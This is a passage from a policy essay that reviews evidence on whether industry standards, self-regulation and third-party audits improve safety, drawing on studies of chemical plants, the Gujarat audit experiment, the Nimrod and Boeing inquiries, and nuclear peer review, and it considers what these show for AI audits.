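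The requirements of EN 18286 depend partly on how it defines quality. In the draft, quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The drafters noted that this differs from the usual ISO meaning, which includes what customers expect. A provider must "establish, document, implement and maintain" the processes that its system needs. The word "implement" means that having written procedures that nobody uses would not comply, but someone has to check more than the documents to find this out. Smith explains that for most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own quality management system. Outside assessors must examine the system only for certain biometric products, so the seller of the hiring software can decide for itself whether its staff follow the procedures.

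## Whether standards change what companies do

American chemical companies also judged their own compliance under Responsible Care, a programme their trade association started in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage the reputation of all of them. In a case study of the Canadian version, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop call Responsible Care an attempt at "a fundamental change in corporate culture".

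The programme resembles many AI standards, and it is old enough that researchers have checked its results. The US government collects figures on toxic chemical releases and serious accidents at plants, so researchers could compare members with other firms.

### A standard that an industry wrote for itself

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures and specialist staff but let each company set its own targets. A duty to keep reducing waste, for example, might lead one company to redesign its production and another to use less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

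King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in 1990, and 160 in 1996. For each plant, King and Lenox added up the yearly releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry.

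Companies whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than other firms, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ). King and Lenox also measured the yearly percentage fall in each firm's total emissions. After 1990, that fall grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could report large cuts even if the programme had contributed nothing to them.

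King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. Membership could also give a company some protection after an accident, because the company could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox did not conclude that the programme made members worse. When they compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left after 1990, so this comparison relied on few cases. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms at the start. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not sped up improvement.

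In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that King and Lenox relied partly on a production index that plants filled in inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used better data on plant size, extended the period to 2001 and corrected for differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. They too found no reduction in pollution on average, and some of their estimates show members doing worse than comparable plants.

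### Who joins a programme

Selection is the main difficulty in all such studies, because companies that adopt a standard may already differ from those that don't. Suppose plants with a safety certificate have 3 injuries a year for every 100 workers, and other plants have 5. The certificate may have prevented injuries, or plants that were already safer may have applied for it because they expected to pass.

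Researchers can match each certified plant with an uncertified one of the same size, industry and earlier injury rate. They can also compare changes over time. If injuries fell from 4 to 3 at certified plants and from 6 to 5 at the others, the drop was the same in both groups, so there is no sign that the certificate helped.

Neither method rules out every other cause. A new head of safety might apply for the certificate and repair the machines in the same year, and injuries would then fall even if the certificate had no effect. This is a particular problem for studying safety culture, because Manheim argues that standards work where people already care about safety, and no database records how much they care.

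Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, at 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Members of Responsible Care had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but that may be because members ran more dangerous plants.

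To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked for a factor that made firms more likely to join Responsible Care but did not itself affect accidents. US law already required plants to install equipment that captures certain hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a lot of these pollutants could therefore meet Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and get good publicity for joining. Capturing fumes before they leave a chimney does not stop a tank from bursting, so the equipment itself should not affect accidents.

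With this method, they estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. The estimate is shaky. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that members would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate among non-members. When the researchers matched similar plants instead, the estimate dropped to 0.66. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents, but possibly far fewer than the first estimate suggests.

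Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also suggest why accidents might fall when pollution didn't. Chief executives had to sign reports on safety, and those from leading firms put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. Managers who pay attention can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, and the company saves on insurance and legal claims. Cutting pollution often takes expensive new equipment and mostly benefits the neighbours. If they are right, a voluntary AI standard should reduce risks that already cost developers money, such as a model leaking customers' data, more than it reduces harm to people who are not customers.

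King and Lenox had proposed that "informed outsiders" should check on members, and from 2005 the association required outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic tested the effect of this change in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, comparing members with other firms before and after it, using data from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Accidents are so rare that they could have missed a modest effect, but outside certification did not guarantee a large improvement.

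### Certified management systems

ISO 9001, like EN 18286, is a standard for quality management systems, but it is meant for organisations of every kind. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied what happened to employees at nearly 1,000 California companies, some of which adopted the standard. About 6 in every 1,000 yearly company records show an adoption. They therefore estimated how likely each company was to adopt, based on its characteristics, and compared adopters with non-adopters that were similarly likely to adopt.

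Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted ISO 9001, but the total cost of injuries did not. The standard may have prevented only minor injuries, or companies may have recorded fewer of them. Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. That difference is large enough to suggest that adopters may have been better run to begin with, in ways the matching missed, though good record-keeping may also help a firm survive.

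A quality standard isn't primarily about safety, so it would be unfair to expect too much of it. OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, but it too required only processes and procedures. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether certified workplaces were safer. According to an earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, they matched records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

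Bureau Veritas, which sells such certificates and has an interest in the result, reports that safer organisations were the ones that sought them. It also presents the study as evidence that the systems make workplaces safer. Both can be true, and the difference doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants a safe supplier. It matters to a legislator because, if safe firms are merely more likely to seek certificates, requiring a dangerous firm to get one won't make it safer. Employers also report their own injury figures, so a firm that wants to look safe has a reason to leave injuries out.

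Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets and found better safety, sales growth, productivity and profits than they would have expected without certification. The gains were larger where production was complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Formal procedures may be most useful where no single person can keep the whole process in mind, as with large AI models. But these firms had all chosen to be certified, and they made physical goods.

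An average across certified firms can hide a big difference between those that use a standard and those that only display it. In 2011, Aravind and Christmann grouped firms certified to ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, by how thoroughly they put it into practice. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that firms that had spent little time or money on maintaining their systems had no better environmental performance than uncertified firms.

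This is about as close as statistical studies have come to observing decoupling. Every certificate was genuine, but customers could learn little from it about the firms that had neglected the work behind it. Thorough firms may have been greener for other reasons, so the study doesn't prove that an indifferent firm would improve if somebody made it follow the standard every day.

### Promises to regulators

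The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Companies that use this offer promise to police themselves, and some do. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which ones kept that promise.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that promises reform to escape a penalty has most of what it wanted once it has made the promise. A company that volunteers probably has some other reason to reform, and inspections then make it harder to neglect the work.

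Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. A companion paper by the same two researchers similarly concluded that self-policing can help firms with good records but is unlikely to improve those with a history of violations, according to *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* in strategy+business. Self-regulation therefore seems to work least well on the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that it can build on a company's willingness to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

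A plant's past record is again partly the result of selection. A poor record may reflect old equipment, a lack of money or managers who don't care, and each would need a different remedy. Ideally, a researcher would test the effect of new rules by randomly choosing which companies get them.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons of the year, samples its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board.

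The plant hired and paid its auditor. The system had strict safeguards on paper, such as a limit of three consecutive years for an audit firm at the same plant and the board's power to strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use, and the industry had gone to court to get rid of the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up.

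In two regions, 473 plants needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers and the board randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose the auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

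Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of plants were within it, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

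Across all pollutants, the two systems compare as follows.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the result. The auditors needed a client who could not dismiss them and a real chance that somebody would check their work, and they did not need a new attitude to honesty first.

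About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution itself and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

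The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and about 60% under the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but mostly not by enough to comply. They had little reason to go further, because the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than a tenth of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants therefore responded more to the punishments they could expect than to the limit itself.

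The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus may have mattered. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but describe these figures as far from definitive. Given more than two years, plants might also have found ways to influence the engineers who did the rechecks.

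### How much of this applies to AI

In nearly all auditing, as in Gujarat, the auditor has a conflict of interest because the audited party does the hiring. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that works otherwise, and under the White House accord AI companies are to hire their own auditors. There is no obvious reason to expect AI auditors to resist pressure from a client better than environmental auditors do, so the finding about auditors probably carries over to AI better than the finding about pollution.

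Repeating the experiment with AI companies would be much harder. Suppose a researcher picked three of the six companies in the accord at random, assigned them auditors, and let the other three choose their own. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even if assigning auditors had no effect, the three companies with assigned auditors would all do better than the other three one time in 20. A smaller difference could too easily be luck to show that assigning auditors helped.

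Experimenting within companies would be more practical. A second team could repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests on the same version of a model, much as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes having a second auditor repeat an audit. A single company might supply hundreds of test results, enough to show whether auditors report accurately, though the results would not show whether the company had become safer.

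Far more companies sell high-risk software, such as tools for ranking job applicants, so researchers could use ordinary statistics to study them. But the requirements do not apply until December 2027, and most of these companies will check their own quality management systems, so researchers can't randomly assign auditors to them.

It is also hard to tell whether standards reduce harms that are rare. King and Lenox decided against using accidents to judge chemical firms because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one firm. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had only 304 accidents in 23,780 yearly plant records. At that rate, twenty AI developers would have about one accident among them every four years, and it would take decades to see whether developers with better audits had fewer. For the most severe risks in the frontier safety frameworks, such as help with biological weapons, waiting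 for enough cases would be unacceptable.

Researchers could count something more frequent, such as failed safety tests or wrongful rejections, but they would first have to agree on what to count. Everybody in Gujarat knew what 150 milligrams per cubic metre meant, so an auditor who reported a false reading was plainly lying. An AI auditor deciding whether testing was "appropriate" can be generous to a client without writing anything false, and a second auditor who disagrees may simply have a different opinion. Assigning auditors at random would still remove the reason to be generous, but rechecks and bonuses for accuracy would be much less useful until a standard specifies something that two auditors can measure in the same way.

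Duflo and colleagues expected some details to change in other markets. An auditor who needs months to understand a client's systems should stay for longer than a year, and this surely applies to auditors of large AI developers. In a market with few auditors, each has more of a reputation to lose, which should encourage honesty. But they add that American experience around the financial crisis shows that concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

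The pollution board could also cut off a plant's electricity, and often did. Honest audits would have changed little if the board had ignored them. An AI company that receives a bad audit will need a comparable reason to act on it, such as a fine, a lost customer or bad press.

### Who wrote the rules

These studies of standards and audits show that a standard written by industry can fail to reduce pollution and that a certificate can mean very little. None of them tested the effect of who drafted the standard, so they do not show whether a trade union or a consumer group on the committee would have improved the standard or the certificate.

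The results above can't be used to compare Responsible Care, which came from one industry, with the ISO standards, which come from national standards bodies. They concern emissions in one case and injuries in the other, at different firms and in different years. King and Lenox recommended research on comparisons of this kind, with the ISO's environmental standard and the principles of CERES, a coalition for environmentally responsible business, as candidates.

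Responsible Care also had some outside input through a Public Advisory Panel, which the industry abolished in 2000, according to *Environmental Ethics*, a critical account of the programme. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already argued that the chemical industry needed a tripartite approach instead of self-regulation alone. Gunningham inferred this from the programme's weaknesses rather than from observing a tripartite system do better.

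Forestry might offer a fairer test. The Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental, social and business members equal shares of the vote on its standards, whereas the Sustainable Forestry Initiative began as a programme of the American paper industry's trade association. Researchers could compare similar forests under the two labels, before and after certification. Selection bias would still be a problem, since a company that wants to change little can choose the easier label.

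The Gujarat experiment provides one piece of incidental evidence on participation. Duflo and colleagues designed the new system with the pollution board, and the plants learned of it from a letter. The dirtiest plants still reduced their pollution. Companies can evidently change their conduct under rules they did not help to write, at least when the regulator punishes the worst offenders. The experiment was not designed to test whether the plants would have done more if they had been consulted first.

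## Good paperwork and poor safety in accident inquiries and case studies

The researchers in Gujarat knew what auditors reported and what came out of the chimneys, but they did not observe the conversations between auditors and plant managers. Accident inquiries reveal more about what happened inside an organization, because investigators can read years of internal papers, question the people who signed them, and trace how a hazard passed through several offices without anybody dealing with it.

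### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An RAF board concluded that fuel had probably touched a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The government then asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why nobody had dealt with the danger earlier, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

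Much of his answer concerns the Nimrod's safety case. Since September 2002, British regulations had required a safety case for every military aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The first Nimrod had entered service in 1969, so its safety case had to cover a design already decades old. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

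Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's executive summary. According to the summary, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire at the hot pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, also signed without reading the reports carefully. It then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and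 rated H73 "Tolerable".

The safety case therefore listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. A rule that only required a list of hazards would have made no difference. The safety case resembled the risk assessment at the second imaginary hiring-software company, which recorded a missing test and shipped its software anyway.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation for why nobody noticed is that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The organisations also relied on one another. In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave described a ministry with so many committees and rules that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what, and a culture that rewarded conformity over asking awkward questions.

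The staff at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, were the people most likely to ask such questions. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that none of them had helped to write the safety case and that very few knew it existed.

Financial pressure also played a part, as the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The Nimrod Review's chapter on the cuts reports that an airworthiness team had warned of low staffing and declining experience as early as 1998. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

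Haddon-Cave thought a coroner was unjustified in accusing the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety", because the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure. This complicates Manheim's view that compliance depends on whether people care. Officers who would have been horrified by a crash still let a bad document through, because they trusted the process that produced it. He was harsher about the safety case itself, though, and used the word "cynicism".

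Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but he wanted the Ministry of Defence to write them in-house, shorten them, rename them "Risk Cases" and give front-line crews and engineers a major part in the work. A new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, followed in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave supported the recommendation on front-line staff with evidence from the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. A report for that inquiry argued that employees who help to produce a safety case feel they own it and are more committed to it. Senior railway executives said that their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable. This is the authorship argument applied to people writing about their own work, rather than to a standards manager on a committee.

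### Boeing's procedures and what staff made of them

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A 2020 law required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint a panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its 27 findings are in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

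Boeing had a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The procedures reflected the frameworks of the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the FAA had accepted the system in 2020. The panel thought Boeing had written the documents mainly to comply with those frameworks. The documents described the duties of safety specialists but mostly only implied everyone else's, and many employees did not know what the system was for. The only explanation Boeing gave for revising its main manual was "Major Rewrite". It counted how many people completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

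Executives' bonuses had a similar weakness. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual award for 2022. Under a separate long-term scheme, executives had to complete a course on the safety management system.

In 2009, long before Boeing adopted a safety management system, the FAA asked whether it should require manufacturers to have one. Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but preferred voluntary adoption, expected only small benefits for itself, and did not want a rule to disrupt its existing safety processes. The FAA's 2015 rule covered only certain airlines and other operators, but Boeing pledged in a legal settlement that year to introduce a system. When the panel held its interviews, Boeing employees were still saying that the new system should not disrupt the old ones. They ran side by side, and the panel could not tell the new system's measurements from those of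 the old ones.

The FAA may have left manufacturers out of the 2015 rule for reasons other than Boeing's reply. Still, the reply shows that consultation can reveal a company's reservations without removing them. A drafter who reads such a reply might learn more about how the company will apply the standard than about what the standard should contain.

In its findings on reprisals, the panel reported that ordinary employees could raise problems through a confidential portal called Speak Up, but many distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their manager. The manager might solve the problem, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded it. Managers who decided on pay and promotion could also investigate reports from their own staff, which made some employees hesitate to report problems.

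The other group consisted of more than 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them, and the panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing could still use salary decisions and furlough rankings against them. Some said that their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Some engineers also still answered to their old supervisors, even though this had changed "on paper".

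The panel compared Boeing with official guidance and its members' own experience, not with other manufacturers, so its findings can't show whether Boeing was worse than its competitors. Boeing's lawyers had also briefed some interviewees, which may have made them more guarded. The training had become more practical each year, and the panel praised a programme in which trained employees explained the system to their own work groups.

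In January 2024, shortly before the expert panel finished its work, the cover over an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. US accident investigators found that factory workers had removed the cover for a repair without recording the removal, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it. Boeing had too many documents about safety management, but the next shift had no record of the removal from which to learn that the bolts needed checking.

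In 2024 the FAA extended its requirement for safety management systems to aircraft manufacturers. That September it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, and the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) says the agency is tracking the completion of each one. Tracking completion could repeat the mistake Boeing made with its training figures unless the FAA also checks what employees now understand.

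In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the people acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The panel was interviewing staff about such pressure during the same period.

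### One safety system at several mines

Boeing employees who approved aircraft for the FAA felt less supported if they worked outside the main factories in Washington state. Such differences between one company's sites are useful to researchers because they share a head office and much the same paperwork.

In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied Australian mining companies whose head offices had elaborate safety systems and wanted them to work. Some mines applied the systems in earnest, while others complied only superficially. The written systems could not explain this difference, which Gunningham and Sinclair attributed largely to mistrust, especially between workers and managers.

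Mistrust could have this effect by discouraging reports. A miner who expects a reprimand for reporting a near miss will probably keep quiet, and the mine will then appear to head office to have very few near misses. But poor safety may also cause mistrust, since workers have good reason to distrust managers who neglect safety. In either case, a drafting committee can require a reporting procedure, but better wording is unlikely to convince workers that it is safe to use if local managers have broken promises for ten years.

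### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

The best-known favourable case is the American nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. Joseph Rees recounted its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a title that refers to the companies' fear that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

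INPO sent teams to each plant that included experienced staff from other companies. The teams watched people work as well as reading records, so it was harder to satisfy them with good paperwork alone. INPO then gave the plant an unpublished rating. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives learned how the plants compared. The head of a badly run company had to sit among colleagues who knew its plants were badly run and whose own businesses were at risk as a result.

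This pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left. Rees saw the regulator's power in the background as essential to INPO's influence.

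Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO's contribution is uncertain because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and every American operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. Inspectors from INPO and the regulator missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

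INPO is an awkward example for supporters of broad stakeholder input. No consumer group or trade union had a vote on its ratings, and the public could not see them. Ayres and Braithwaite would have given such groups all the information the regulator had. Secrecy probably made inspectors and plant managers franker with each other, but it also forced outsiders to take the industry's word that the inspections were strict.

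AI developers share some of INPO's conditions and lack others.

| Condition among nuclear operators | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| An accident at one company threatened all of them | Partly shared: a disaster could bring stricter laws for everyone, but rivals might also gain customers |
| Most companies sold power in separate territories, so they could share methods | Largely absent: developers compete directly, and a visiting inspector might see trade secrets |
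| Visiting staff knew what good operation looked like | Partly shared: engineers understand one another's work, but tests for severe risks are immature |
| A regulator could shut down a plant | Uneven: the EU can enforce the AI Act, while the White House accord is voluntary |
| Every operator joined | Absent: six companies are in the American accord, and many others build AI |

Competition is probably the hardest of these to overcome. A nuclear company lost nothing when a distant plant copied its maintenance routine, but an AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to the company whose engineers inspected it.

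*Unsafe at any AUC* mentions one advantage for AI, which is that its leading experts are in such demand that they can leave a company they consider unserious about safety, and some do. The paper also lists nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and finance among the industries that changed when they recognised that their survival depended on safety, but finds that technology companies recognise this unevenly at best. The chemical industry is a doubtful example, since King and Lenox found no sign that its own programme had sped up improvement.

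### Documents about AI

AI developers already produce a lot of documentation, including descriptions of their data sets and of what their models can and can't do. There has been little research into whether this makes anyone safer, according to *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It argues that documents help only if people use them to make decisions, and that a large amount of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none.

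The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, one of the paper's examples, shows how changes on paper can hide a warning. The bank's risk department found in a test that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. It responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. An AI developer could similarly change the threshold of a safety test that its model has just failed.

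People can also complete a document honestly and still miss the danger. The developers of an American healthcare model worried about bias, but they used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. Ticking a box marked "bias considered" would not have caught the mistake. A doctor or patient who knew why costs were low might have caught it if asked what the costs meant.

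*Unsafe at any AUC* cites a 2025 study of the American AI industry, which found that companies usually consulted stakeholders late and mainly sought commercially relevant concerns. The study also found that companies rarely included people who were affected by a system but did not use it, such as rejected job applicants.

According to the paper, appointing an official critic would probably not solve the problem. In experiments, a devil's advocate had limited effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was only a role. Engineers had repeatedly warned against launching Challenger in cold weather, but NASA had no rule, agreed in advance, that would have made their objection decisive.

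Large internet companies have a similar rule for keeping their services running. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and if the service exceeds this "error budget", engineers can hold back new features. Executives can usually override them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. An AI developer could treat an unfinished safety test the same way.

This would be harder to enforce, because an outage costs a company far more than a wrongful rejection does. The paper accepts that regulation or other outside pressure has to make the commitment binding where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

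### Hindsight and the choice of failures

Governments hold inquiries into aircraft that have had accidents, so the findings don't show how many aircraft without accidents also have bad safety cases. Suppose 100 types of aircraft each have a safety case, 80 of the safety cases are bloated and badly checked, and five types have accidents at random. On average, four of the five inquiries will find a bad safety case, even though the safety cases had nothing to do with the accidents.

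The Nimrod inquiry is open to this objection. Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults, including obscure language, needless length and audits that checked the process but not the substance. He said military safety cases in general had these faults, yet most of the aircraft they covered did not explode. The faults may have raised the risk, but they are not a reliable sign that a particular aircraft will crash.

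Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn the outcome of an event tend to judge that outcome to have been more likely all along. H73 stands out in the Nimrod file because we know about the fire, but in 2004 it was one open hazard among many. The leader of the ministry's team told the inquest that they would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if they had known what they learned later, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

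Others disputed Haddon-Cave's conclusions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports that most of the wreckage had disappeared and that BAE Systems replied that the cause "will never finally be determined". A self-published critique, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, accuses him of disregarding evidence of failures from the 1980s and says that the people he named had no right of reply. If the decline began earlier, the cuts after 1998 explain less of it than he thought.

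His claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss is also uncertain. Somebody would have had to recognise the danger and either pay for a repair or ground the fleet in the eighteen months between the end of the work and the fire. That was quite possible, but an inquiry can't test whether it would have happened.

The objection does not change the facts about the paperwork. QinetiQ signed reports it had not read, and this would have been true even if XV230 had landed safely. The inquiry therefore shows how an expensive, official safety document can pass through three organisations without a proper check, but not how common this is.

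The other cases are less exposed to hindsight. Boeing had a bad record, so it was not a random choice of subject, but the review panel did not have to explain a particular accident and began work ten months before the exit panel blew out. The Australian study included both mines where the safety system worked and mines where it didn't.

### Warning signs that an outsider can check

Several signs recur in these cases. They are most useful if people can look for them before an accident, when nobody yet knows which hazard will matter.

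| Warning sign | Where it appeared | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| People sign documents they have not read | Nimrod | Ask a signatory which hazards are still open |
| Open problems vanish at sign-off, or the assumptions change | Nimrod, Silicon Valley Bank | Pick several closed items and ask what work closed them |
| The staff who do the work don't know the document | Nimrod, Boeing | Ask them what it requires of them |
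| Managers count courses and pages | Boeing | Test what people learned |
| Staff avoid the official reporting channel | Boeing | Compare its log with what staff say in private |
| Past success counts as proof of safety | Nimrod, Challenger | Ask what evidence would change the managers' minds |
| Schedules or budgets outrank safety | Nimrod, Boeing, Challenger | Look for a launch or delivery that somebody stopped |

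An auditor could not make any of these checks from the files alone, but most would take only a few days of conversation. At the second hiring-software company, the auditor could ask who had read the risk assessment and when the six-week test would start. Staff could rehearse their answers, so it helps to choose the people and the closed items at random.

Nobody has counted how many organisations with good safety records show the same signs. If half of them do, a company that shows two or three signs may not be in unusual danger. Auditors could start to find out by making the same checks at every company they visit, including those that have never had an accident.

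## Whether safety culture can be measured

An auditor who asks a signatory which hazards are still unresolved learns about that person on that day. Regulators would like to assess the whole organisation, so that they can compare companies and see whether each one improves over time. Assessors mostly gather evidence from questionnaires, interviews and observation, and often place the results on a maturity scale.

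### How assessors go about it

In a questionnaire, employees say how strongly they agree with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Questionnaires are cheap and can be anonymous, so they reach people who would never speak up in a meeting. But staff can answer only the questions the assessors thought to ask. Managers can also raise the scores by picking a good month for the survey, or by hinting that a poor score will mean weeks of extra training.

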